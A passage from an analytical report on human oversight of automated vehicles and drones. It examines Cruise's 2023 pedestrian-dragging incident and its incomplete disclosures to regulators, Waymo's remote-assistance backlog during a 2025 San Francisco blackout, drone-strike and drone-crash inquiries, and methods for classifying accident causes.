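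The two investigations leave some doubt about whether a person had any part in the decision to pull over. In notes made before meeting NHTSA, Cruise staff attributed the rating of "minor collision" to Remote Assistance, whereas Exponent attributes it to the software. Exponent's account fits the timing better, because the car moved off 1.83 seconds after touching the woman, which is too soon for a remote worker to have understood the scene and rated it.

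An assistant might conceivably have stopped the car in the seven seconds of dragging that followed, though it is unclear whether even one who understood at once could have done so. According to Cruise's interview notes, one assistant saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) noted that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw. Cruise could certainly have asked them sooner what they had seen, but it did not interview them until 10 and 12 October, more than a week after the incident.

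By then, managers were making the important decisions. Within minutes of the crash they had a 14-second clip showing the Nissan's role in it, and they concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed their car. Quinn Emanuel later reconstructed what the managers learned in the following hours.

| 3 October 2023 | What Cruise knew | What its staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12:53 am | The Nissan had hit the woman first | Published a statement that did not mention the dragging, of which its drafters were unaware |
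| 2:14 am | The full 45-second video was ready | Nothing, because no notification went out until 6:28 |
| 3:45 am | Data from the remote-assistance centre suggested the car had moved with the woman beneath it | An engineer posted this in a channel with 77 employees |
| 6:45 am | Senior leaders discussed the dragging | Kept the public statement as it was |
| From 9:05 am | More than 100 employees knew | Briefed officials by playing the video, in most meetings without mentioning the dragging |
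| 12:40 pm | Engineers confirmed the dragging and raised the question of grounding the fleet | The chief executive and chief operating officer kept the cars running |

Cruise planned to show the video at the briefings without explaining it and then answer questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. NHTSA had asked in advance whether the software or a remote assistant could tell that the woman was trapped, and in the preparatory meeting Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's movement the "biggest issue". Cruise's staff still did not raise the movement. NHTSA received the full video within hours, and the city's police, fire and transport officials saw it clearly and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

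California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. According to Quinn Emanuel's summary of the order, the department accused Cruise of showing it only part of the video and of not disclosing the car's second movement, which the department learned of from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the whole video, but a forensic review could not establish for certain which version the department saw. On 1 December the California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalised for giving incomplete information and misleading the public. Cruise's leaders dispute parts of these accusations but accept that they did not explain the dragging in their first meetings with regulators.

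Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone meant to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The firm had unlimited access to Cruise's records and interviewed 88 people, so its chronology is probably reliable. Its verdict on motives deserves more caution, because its clients were Cruise and General Motors and it interviewed none of the regulators. Smith (2024) observed in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' own. The firm also recorded that Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon of 3 October that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, although by then senior members of the press team knew this was false. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the US Justice Department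 and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened their own investigations.

The decision to keep the fleet running mattered more for the safety of other people on the street than the press statements did. The two executives considered the evidence too thin to justify grounding the cars, given their overall record, and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case". They had some grounds for this, since Cruise had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before. But the rare part was the Nissan throwing someone into the car's path. Another car could have misjudged the point of impact in a different collision and pulled over with a person underneath. Regulators could have overruled the executives if they had understood this, so the silence about the dragging also weakened outside oversight of their decision.

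### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait until somebody answers. Waymo (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

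Waymo (2026) later reported to the state's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The first traffic signals failed at about noon but caused the cars little trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and assistants took longer to answer, so some cars stood still at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended its passenger service at about 5:55 pm.

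Waymo also counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to retrieve it. Some of these stops had ordinary causes such as traffic jams, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be a count of stops, because Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

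Waymo has not made public how long the cars waited for an answer. When the commission asked how long the stoppages lasted, Waymo gave only the number that lasted more than two minutes. That number implies that the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total. At a hearing in March, Waymo's representatives again declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

The nearest substitute is data from a different queue, the telephone line Waymo runs for emergency services. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The calls averaged five minutes and totalled two hours and 36 minutes, most of which the dispatchers spent on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. During these hours a stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked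 a fire engine on its way to a working fire while a dispatcher waited on the line. The backlog of confirmation requests is a likely cause, but the city does not say why either car was stuck. A third car got in the firefighters' way at the substation soon after 2:18 pm, well before the surge.

A delay of 40 minutes could easily kill a patient, but it is hard to attribute this one to any assistant. Waymo had already made the decisions that mattered when it made its cars wait for an answer and chose how many people would give one. The wait itself did harm in San Francisco, whereas in Austin waiting was safe and the danger was a bad answer. Pressing assistants to clear the backlog faster might have led to more bad answers like the one in Austin.

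Waymo called the outage a novel challenge, and its scale was new, but the city had already had trouble reaching the emergency line. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to send a text message. A power cut also makes many cars ask for help at once, so staffing that is adequate on an average evening can be inadequate during an outage (a later section covers the mathematics of waiting times). Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that robotaxis were also blocking each other, and that such a jam may be difficult to clear when remote assistance handles each car separately.

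Most of the changes Waymo has described reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Waymo's director of product management told a city hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reported. The company also gave its hotline staff more training and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

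Having the cars ask for help less often is probably the right remedy if assistants nearly always told them to go ahead. If assistants sometimes told a car to wait because cross traffic was coming, the change removes a useful check. Waymo's filing does not give the proportion of requests that received each answer.

### Staffing figures and uncounted answers

The most detailed staffing figures come from Waymo, which said that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half of them in the United States, and that the six other companies that answered Senator Markey use no overseas staff. The 70 include a US team that responds to collisions. Only this team can move a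 stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), so fewer people are available for the most awkward cases than the total suggests.

Rides are a better basis than cars for estimating how busy an assistant is. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour, which is roughly 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. If one ride in ten led to a request that took a minute, an assistant would be busy for less than 6 per cent of the time. If every ride led to one, an assistant would be busy for 57 per cent of the time. Both request rates are hypothetical, and the percentages are averages over day and night.

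The worldwide figures also don't show how many assistants were available to San Francisco on the evening of the power cut. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation, although it had published the worldwide totals two weeks before. It had also at first withheld the number of stoppages as confidential business information, then released it voluntarily while reserving the right to withhold similar data in future.

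Waymo's remote-assistance programme passed an audit by the German inspection company TÜV SÜD in November 2025, a month before the power cut, so a programme that met the auditor's standard could evidently still be overwhelmed. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued after the power cut that governments need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate.

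The published cases also over-represent errors that people outside the company could see. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing traffic, the city of San Francisco logs emergency calls, and a crash into a fence must be reported. If a remote assistant wrongly approves a path through roadworks and nothing goes wrong, the error appears in none of these records.

Correct answers are even less likely to become public. After a Waymo car struck a pupil in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. This is known only because the NTSB was investigating the collision. Waymo grades its assistants on correctness, so it presumably knows how often they are wrong. Without that figure, the mistake in Austin doesn't show whether assistants are wrong once in a hundred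 answers or once in a million.

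## Inquiries into drone strikes and drone losses

When the Waymo car in Austin sent a query about the school bus, one remote assistant viewed the scene and answered. Armed forces divide that work among drone crews, video analysts and commanders, and information can change or get lost as it passes between them, even when everyone is paying attention.

The drones in these cases are remotely piloted. They have some automation, such as flying a programmed route when the radio link fails, but people steered them and judged who was in the vehicles below. The strikes are therefore poor evidence about automation complacency or about supervising software that chooses its own actions. They are more useful for studying decisions that rest on other people's descriptions of a distant scene. Cruise's managers also had to rely on others to learn what their car had done. Remote assistants often have only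 seconds to decide, though, whereas these drone crews had hours.

### The Uruzgan strike

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US special forces team and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. They intercepted radio messages calling fighters together for an attack. A few miles to the north, the crew of an American gunship spotted three vehicles driving towards the village. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) points out that the only link between the vehicles and the messages was that they were in the same area. But the air controller, who directed aircraft from beside the team's commander, immediately called the vehicles "bad" and spoke of "trying to get enough to engage".

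Almost four hours later, two US helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. The passengers were civilians travelling together for safety. Most were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban have long persecuted. Elders from their villages named 23 people who were killed. The US Army later made 23 compensation payments, although its investigators had identified only 15 or 16 deaths.

Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's inquiry. His file is about 2,000 pages long and includes 57 interviews and a transcript of everything the drone's crew said during the operation. Geographical Imaginations' essay *Under Afghan Skies (3)* draws on the file page by page, which makes it possible to set out who knew what.

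| Who | Where | Source of information | Power over the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video analysts | Florida | Drone video | Could send typed messages to the drone crew and to Kandahar |
| Predator drone crew | Nevada | Drone video, analysts' messages, radio | Described the scene to the air controller; had one missile left |
| Ground commander and air controller | Khod | Radio reports, intercepted Taliban messages | Could order a strike in self-defence |
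| Helicopter crews | Uruzgan | Radio, until they arrived | Fired once the controller had cleared them |
| Special forces operations centre | Kandahar | Drone video, typed messages, the commander's reports | Could tell the commander not to strike |

The ground commander needed nobody's permission if he judged that the vehicles posed an imminent threat to his troops. Under the US rules of engagement, "imminent" did not have to mean immediate, which left much to individual judgement. In later testimony, the commander said the vehicles were 15 to 20 minutes from Khod, an officer at Kandahar said 35 to 45 minutes, and one of the helicopter pilots thought about three hours.

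### How reports changed on the way to the commander

| Subject | Original report | What others heard or recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Children, about 5:38 am | Analysts: two children at one vehicle | Pilot to controller: "two possible children" |
| Children, about 7:38 am | Pilot to controller: two possible children | "Adolescents", then only one adolescent |
| Weapons | Crew and analysts at 5:34 am: one possible rifle | Kandahar's log at 5:36: 43 to 55 people in two groups carrying weapons. Helicopter crew: trucks with heavy weapons |
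| Direction of travel, 7:10 am | Analysts: leaving the area, too far from the troops to be flanking them | The crew did not pass this on |
| Request for aircraft | Commander: a precaution in case of a fight | Helicopter crews: troops already in a fight |

The people who made these changes could usually give a reason. The pilot told investigators that the crew added "possible" when they were unsure of an analyst's report, but during the operation he had complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. When the controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers, the drone's sensor operator guessed that they were about 12, and the analysts accepted the word "adolescents". The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder observes that only the description of the scene had changed in those two minutes.

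Whether a report says "children" or "adolescents" can change the estimated risk of killing civilians. Suppose, hypothetically, that a commander puts the odds that some vehicles are hostile at 9 to 1 (90 per cent). If children are five times as likely to travel with civilians as with fighters, a report of children cuts the odds to 9 to 5 (64 per cent), so a strike would have more than one chance in three of killing civilians. If adolescents are only 1.2 times as likely to travel with civilians, a report of adolescents cuts the odds only to 9 to 1.2 (88 per cent).

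When evidence was missing, the crew also assumed whatever favoured the commander's side. When the camera showed no rifles, the pilot suggested that the men had hidden them in their clothes. After two American jets flew over, the vehicles turned west, away from Khod, and the crew began looking for roads the vehicles could take to circle back. The pilot later called this "the most conservative call", meaning the safest one for the troops on the ground. One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, took a conservative call to mean holding fire.

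But the analysts were not a reliable check on weapons. During a stop for prayers, they and the crew identified two weapons that did not exist. The record of the analysts' messages is also imperfect. The sergeant who read them aloud for the inquiry later said that every sighting before the strike had been called only "possible", although none of the messages he read about children contained that word. The mention of "heavy weapons" may have come from an earlier report about a different group, south of the village.

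### Who could have stopped the strike

Staff at Kandahar had the best chance to stop the strike. Overnight, a captain who had been in the post for three weeks ran the operations centre while all three senior officers slept, and he made no log entry for two hours after 5:36. A more experienced officer relieved him at 7:35 and fetched the unit's lawyer. According to Geographical Imaginations, the lawyer advised that the grounds for a strike were insufficient, because the vehicles were moving away, had shown no hostile intent and probably carried children. A colleague had measured the vehicles as 12.8 km from the troops. The unit's commander then agreed to have other helicopters stop the vehicles so that troops could search them.

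Nobody told the ground commander in time. The centre at Kandahar had to type a message to the drone crew in Nevada, who would radio the air controller, who would ask the commander to switch on a satellite phone. Meanwhile, the commander had concluded that Taliban fighters were surrounding him, and the helicopters were cleared to fire at 8:43. The commander testified that he had reported his decision to Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30, but the reports available to the investigators ended at 6:50. The day officer at Kandahar insisted that staff there would have stopped the strike if they had known.

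Seeing the video did not guarantee a better judgement. At 8:20 a colonel at the higher headquarters in Bagram phoned Kandahar to press for a strike because he believed the vehicles were approaching Khod. He had been watching the live feed but had not looked at a map, and he had missed the on-screen symbol that showed which way the vehicles were going.

McHale found that the strike complied with the rules of engagement but went against the intent of a directive on reducing civilian deaths issued by General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander in Afghanistan. He called the drone crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", as CTV News reported, and he faulted the command posts for failing to give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. He also judged the ground commander "overly tasked" and attributed this to the lack of help from the command posts. During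 those hours, the commander was directing a search in which his troops detained 70 men, while also following intercepted messages, checkpoint reports and the drone crew's updates.

A separate Air Force investigation was less critical of the pilot, concluding that he had acted responsibly by reporting the vehicles' positions and leaving the commander to judge whether they were flanking. But the commander made that judgement without knowing that the analysts disagreed.

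McHale argued that the crew could have prevented the strike by passing on what the analysts saw. Reporting the direction of travel could plausibly have done so, but reporting the children is less likely to have, because the controller already knew that children might be present and responded by asking whether they were old enough to fight. The plan at Kandahar was probably the better safeguard, since it would have replaced the strike with a search whatever the commander believed. However, the officers who said they would have enforced the plan had an interest in saying so.

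### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans at the city's airport. A strike cell in Qatar, a team responsible for preventing further attacks, mistook an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, for a terrorist about to attack the airport. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the team made a series of assumptions during the eight hours it followed him. Ahmadi worked for the Afghan programme of a California-based charity. The dead included three of his children, and the youngest victim was two, according to CIVIC, which campaigns to protect civilians in war.

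Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly in the strike. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes his conclusion that "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" had led to the deaths. Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Ahmadi spent the day driving around the city, which is consistent with both a bomb plot and an ordinary working day.

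Said also found that video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch (Kaufman and Liebermann, *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*). He thought the analysts could easily have missed the child (The Washington Times, 2021). But the organisation had the information, so the decision was avoidable in the sense used here even if nobody noticed the child. Someone whose only task was to look for civilians might have noticed. The full report remains classified, and outsiders cannot trace the failed communications from person to person as they can for Uruzgan.

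Said found no violation of the law and recommended no disciplinary action. He left the matter to commanders, according to The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*, and nobody was held to account. Critics objected, and The Intercept (2021) argued that the evidence behind such strikes is often "razor thin". Said replied that he had found no misconduct or negligence. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes him telling reporters that he had spent weeks reviewing data that the strike team had to review in hours.

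This is a fair answer to the charge that individual analysts were careless, but a weaker one to the charge against the organisation, because somebody senior had decided how much checking a strike required. Said's recommendations were about procedures, whereas McChrystal punished six officers after Uruzgan, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reported. Neither inquiry provides evidence on whether punishing people makes later crews more careful or only more guarded in what they report.

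### The Nogales crash

A pilot can also misunderstand the state of his own aircraft. At about 3:50 am on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone on patrol for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft had a wingspan of 66 feet and could weigh up to 10,000 pounds, so it could easily have killed someone.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains the sequence. The control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. On whichever console was flying the aircraft, moving one lever to the middle position cut off the engine's fuel. On the camera operator's console, the same lever normally adjusted the camera and usually sat in the middle. The checklist required moving that lever forward before transferring control to the console. When the pilot's console froze,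 he transferred control without doing this, which shut down the engine.

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display was not showing engine data, and the system sounded the same tone for every fault. He could not tell whether this console had frozen too, so he sent the aircraft onto its automatic route for a lost connection. It followed the route without power, sank too low for the radio link to reach it, and could not restart its own engine. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly. The crew of a similar Coast Guard aircraft had done so in 2004.

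The agency and its contractor, General Atomics, which built the aircraft and employed the pilot, had ample warning that the consoles could freeze. They had frozen nine times in the previous three months, including twice before take-off on the day of the crash. Staff treated the fault as routine and restarted the system each time. The pilot had 519 hours on an earlier Predator without this lever but only 27 on the Predator B. The agency had approved him to fly it only with an instructor in the control station, but the instructor was in another building and the pilot had to telephone him. The agency was also responsible for regulating its own flights, and the staff who oversaw the contractor's maintenance lacked engineering expertise.

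The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absent instructor as the probable cause. It listed the frozen consoles, poor maintenance and weak agency oversight as associated factors, and addressed 17 of its 22 recommendations to the agency. A proposed design change would have blocked the transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. This would probably be more dependable than a checklist because it would also work when a pilot is flustered.

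### Testing the shared pattern

In all three cases, the organisation had information that might have prevented the harm, but the person who acted either did not receive it or did not recognise it. The information was a lawyer's advice at Kandahar, a few seconds of video in Kabul, and a warning at Nogales that was hard to pick out from the others on the display. In the two strikes, people had also settled on an explanation early and used it to interpret later evidence.

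Confirmation bias is the less certain part of this pattern. Investigators already know that civilians died when they look for signs that somebody should have known, which makes the signs seem clearer than they were (hindsight bias, discussed in the next section). The evidence from Uruzgan is stronger than the evidence from Kabul because the Uruzgan transcript records how the crew treated contrary reports before anyone knew the outcome. For Kabul, the public has mainly Said's conclusion.

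It is unclear even from the transcript whether the crew's reasoning was unusual. The sensor operator recalled a strike some weeks earlier in which a crew had watched men for hours without seeing a rifle, and photographs taken afterwards showed weapons. This is only an anecdote, and a crew is more likely to remember the times its suspicions proved right. But it gave him some reason to think that seeing no weapons meant little. If the passengers at Uruzgan had been Taliban, the same remarks might have been seen as evidence of experience.

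As with the road crashes, there is no comparison with cases that ended well, in this case strikes that hit the intended target and strikes that somebody called off. The Uruzgan file describes a strike that was nearly cancelled. If the plan at Kandahar had reached the ground commander a few minutes earlier, troops would have searched the vehicles and let the passengers go, and probably nobody would have examined the crew's language.

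Holder recommends that states release transcripts, video and audio from apparently unproblematic strikes as well as from mistakes. The US military has considered gathering some of this material. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, a study for the armed forces, describes a shared page for "specific incidents or near-incidents", but it is on a classified network that outside researchers cannot use. The Nogales crash comes closest to allowing a comparison between failures that ended in a crash and failures that did not, because the logbook recorded nine earlier console failures without a crash. However, the NTSB's letter does not report whether pilots followed the checklist those times.

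## Counts of causes across many accidents

An inquiry into one accident cannot show whether its causes are common. To find out, researchers read many accident reports, assign each accident to one or more categories, such as "display design" or "procedural error", and count the accidents in each category. The resulting percentages depend on somebody's judgement about every accident, even though they look more objective than the reports they come from.

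A double accident with the US Army's Shadow drone shows how counts of causes can depend on the analyst. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) describes how a failed automatic landing damaged one Shadow. The crew commanded its engine to stop, but its antenna was broken, so the command never arrived and stayed pending in the control station. When the crew took control of a second Shadow as it came in to land, the station sent it the pending command and it crashed. Williams, a researcher at the Federal Aviation Administration, recorded both a procedural error, because the crew had skipped items on the checklist for taking control, and a display problem, because the crew had no clear sign that the command was still waiting. Another analyst could reasonably have chosen only one of these causes.

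### What analysts count as a cause

Most counts of drone accidents draw on the work of James Reason, a British psychologist who compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason distinguished active errors from latent conditions. Active errors are made by people at the controls and take effect almost immediately. Latent conditions usually come from managers and designers, and can lie dormant for years. The Nogales pilot's skipped checklist was an active error, and the console lever with two functions was a latent condition.

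The American researchers Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell thought this picture was too vague for investigators because Reason had not specified what the holes were. They developed a list of categories from US Navy and Marine Corps accident reports and spent five years testing it with military and civilian users, according to *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* (2025). The list became the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has four levels.

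| HFACS level | What belongs there | Example from an earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors of skill, decision or perception; violations of rules | The Tempe operator's use of her phone |
| Preconditions | The operator's state, teamwork, physical and technical surroundings | Nearly identical consoles at Nogales |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor oversight, badly planned work, known problems left alone | Uber's rare checks of cabin recordings |
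| Organisational influences | Culture, staffing, money and equipment | Uber's lack of a safety department |

In HFACS, "supervision" means managers' oversight of the crew. The people this report calls supervisors, such as test operators and remote assistants, usually appear at the first two levels.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed the AcciMap in 1997. The analyst draws a chart with several levels, from equipment and surroundings at the bottom to government at the top. Each decision or condition goes on the level where it arose, with lines to whatever it affected. A factor is anything on the chart with a line leading towards the accident. The method has no fixed list of categories, so analysts cannot simply add up the factors on different charts. *Road Collision Investigation Project* (Stanton, 2022) sets out a common classification so that factors can be added up across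 charts of several types of road collision.

Nancy Leveson, an American engineer, published the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) in 2004. She treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst identifies who or what should control each part of the system, then looks for missing or wrong commands, missing feedback, and false beliefs about what is being controlled. An HFACS coder would list the Shadow crew's skipped checklist as an unsafe act. A STAMP analyst would record that the crew had no feedback about the pending command and would try to explain the crew's action.

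The choice of accident model partly determines which factor is counted most often. HFACS has many categories of operator error, so errors are easy to record. Analysts using STAMP look for gaps between people and equipment, so they find missing feedback more often.

### Drone accidents

Williams reviewed accidents from 1986 to 2004 in three US armed services. The table covers the four types of drone that had more than a few accidents.

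| Drone | Accidents | Involving human factors | Most frequent human-factor issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 15 (47%) | Landing errors by a pilot beside the runway (7) |
| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 5 (21%) | Overridden authority, alarms, displays and procedures (2 each) |
| Pioneer (Navy) | 239 | 68 (28%) | Landing errors (46) |
| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 8 (67%) | Procedural errors (6) |

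A pilot standing near the landing place steered the Hunter and Pioneer by sight with a hand-held controller. When the aircraft flew towards the pilot, left and right were reversed. The Shadow landed automatically, so its crews made no errors from this reversal, but failures of the landing system were involved in six of its 24 accidents.

Williams declined to combine the four sets because the controls differed so much. In a combined count, landing errors would rank first by a wide margin, with 54 of the 96 human-factor accidents, but 46 of those 54 come from the Pioneer alone. The total would mostly reflect how one aircraft landed in the 1980s and 1990s, which is a poor guide to supervising a vehicle that steers itself.

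His figures on authority are more relevant here because few other counts cover it. In one Hunter accident and two Shadow accidents, someone else on the scene overrode the pilot who was supposed to have the final say. Three cases are too few to support a ranking, but they confirm that unclear authority can lead to damaged aircraft as well as wrongful strikes. Handovers are another recurring problem. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, treats the transfer of control between stations as one of three main flight-control problems with drones, along with reversed controls and automation.

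Tvaryanas and colleagues (2006) analysed the largest HFACS sample, 221 US military drone mishaps (accidents) over ten years. About 60 per cent involved human factors, and failures above the level of the crew's own acts contributed to more than half. In the Air Force, crew errors were associated mainly with the technical environment and the limits of attention and thinking, whereas in the Army the associated conditions included organisational processes and teamwork. A remedy chosen from the combined figures might therefore suit neither service. *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) examined 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from fiscal years 1997 to 2005 for recurring combinations of failures, which counts of single factors cannot show.

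Splitting a cause into smaller categories can lower its rank, even when the accidents are the same. USAARL (2004), the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, classified 56 Army drone accidents under both HFACS and the Army's own scheme, and Williams reports the results for the 18 that involved human error. The individual ranked first under both schemes, with unsafe acts (HFACS) and individual failures (the Army's scheme) each present in 61 per cent of these accidents. Next in the Army's scheme were failures of standards (44 per cent), leadership (33), training (22) and support (6). But HFACS also divides unsafe acts into smaller categories, and the largest of these, decision errors, appeared in only 33 per cent of the accidents. The Army's undivided category of standards failures would rank higher than that.

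The newest large civilian sample comes from Australia. *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* covers 290 reports from May 2008 to December 2019, of which 100 had a human factor as a leading cause. Seventy-five of these were classed as unsafe acts, 25 as preconditions, and none as supervision or organisation. Lack of flying skill was the most frequent cause. Errors of perception were the second most common unsafe act, with 22 cases, and in 21 of them the pilot had misjudged a distance. These errors made up nearly 30 per cent of unsafe acts, compared with about 6 per cent for Australian powered aircraft in general. This is good evidence that distance is hard to judge from the ground.

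Most of these pilots were flying small drones directly, so the sample contains little about supervising automation. One exception is a drone lost off a beach in New South Wales. Someone had selected coordinates in the northern hemisphere while planning the flight. The error had no effect until the radio link failed and the drone automatically set off for the wrong place.

The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributes 40 per cent of Shadow mishaps in fiscal years 2019 to 2021 to human error, compared with 17 per cent in the previous three years. Flying hours fell and the rate of less severe mishaps nearly doubled, so the share probably did not rise just because mechanical failures became rarer. If the overall mishap rate had exactly doubled, human-error mishaps per flying hour would have increased nearly fivefold and other mishaps by less than 50 per cent. Crews who fly less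 may lose skill, but it is impossible to tell from these figures whether this caused the increase or investigators changed how they assigned causes.

None of these samples would include the strikes in Uruzgan or Kabul, which killed the wrong people although the aircraft worked normally. The armed forces classify mishaps by the cost of damage and by injuries to personnel, so the counts mainly cover lost or damaged drones.

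### Automated cars and mining trucks

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems and driverless cars. The reports give the time, place, speed, injuries and a short description. One field records whether there was a driver or operator and, if so, whether that person was a consumer, an employee in the car or a remote employee. Companies can leave this field blank, as Tesla has done.

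The form contains almost nothing else about supervisors. It has no fields for where the driver was looking, how long a remote assistant had been on shift, how many requests were waiting or what the assistant answered. Researchers can use the data to count crashes involving a remote driver, but not to compare busy assistants with idle ones. The form also covers only crashes, so it misses errors like the one in Austin.

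California's annual reports on test cars have come closer to recording the supervisor's work. Companies listed each disengagement, when the software stopped driving or a person took over, and stated who initiated it. They also reported the miles driven, which the federal crash form does not include. But a disengagement usually means that the operator noticed a problem. If an operator misses a hazard and avoids a crash by luck, the reports have no entry for it, although missed hazards are the ones that matter for studying inattention.

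Driverless haul trucks have worked in mines for longer than robotaxis have carried passengers, and they share the mine roads with vehicles that people drive. The official evidence is mostly summaries of single incidents. In 2014 a driverless truck and a water cart with a driver aboard collided at a mine in Western Australia. The state's mines regulator found that the cart's driver was not fully aware of the truck's intended path, and that the mine had poor procedures for managing changes to the roads in the control system. The summary therefore covers both situation awareness and management failure, which is more than most road reports do. However, regulators publish such summaries because they hold a lesson for other mines, so the published cases are not a fair sample of what goes wrong.

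### The Tempe crash under different methods

The best test of how much the method matters is to apply several methods to one accident. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) applied eight to the Uber crash in Tempe. Besides HFACS, AcciMap and a version of STAMP, it used three older methods that break an accident down into a sequence or tree of events, and two newer ones that chart networks of tasks, people and information.

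They found that only AcciMap and STAMP guide the analyst through every level of the system, from the equipment to government policy and budgets. The table applies the definitions of three methods to facts from the NTSB's inquiry.

| Fact about the Tempe crash | HFACS | AcciMap | STAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator was looking at her phone | Unsafe act (violation) | An action, with lines from the decisions that made it likely | The person in control did not brake; the analyst must explain why |
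| The software delayed braking without alerting her | Precondition (technical surroundings) | Condition of the equipment | Missing feedback |
| Uber reduced the crew from two to one | Organisational influence | Company decision | Loss of a check on the operator |
| Arizona did not require a safety plan | No category | Government decision | Missing control by the regulator |

The clearest difference is in the last row. HFACS has no categories for causes outside the organisation that employs the operator, so a researcher who applied it to a hundred test-car crashes would never record state regulation as a cause. But the NTSB named Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor.

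Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, which did best on most of their criteria. The recommendation deserves some caution, because they took two of their four sets of criteria from Rasmussen, who invented AcciMap, and they acknowledge that its good result on one of these sets is unsurprising. They also rated practicality by their own judgement. However, they chose AcciMap over a method that Stanton had helped create. They also noted that AcciMap cannot show how an organisation drifts from safe to unsafe practice over time. Uber's managers seem to have drifted in this way before the Tempe crash.

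Stanton and Salmon's *Actor Map and AcciMap* charts the crash and describes the wider influences on it as necessary for the collision. A chart can't support so strong a claim. A line from Arizona's lax rules to Uber's road tests shows a plausible influence, but if Arizona had required a safety plan, Uber might have submitted one, had it approved and still had the same crash.

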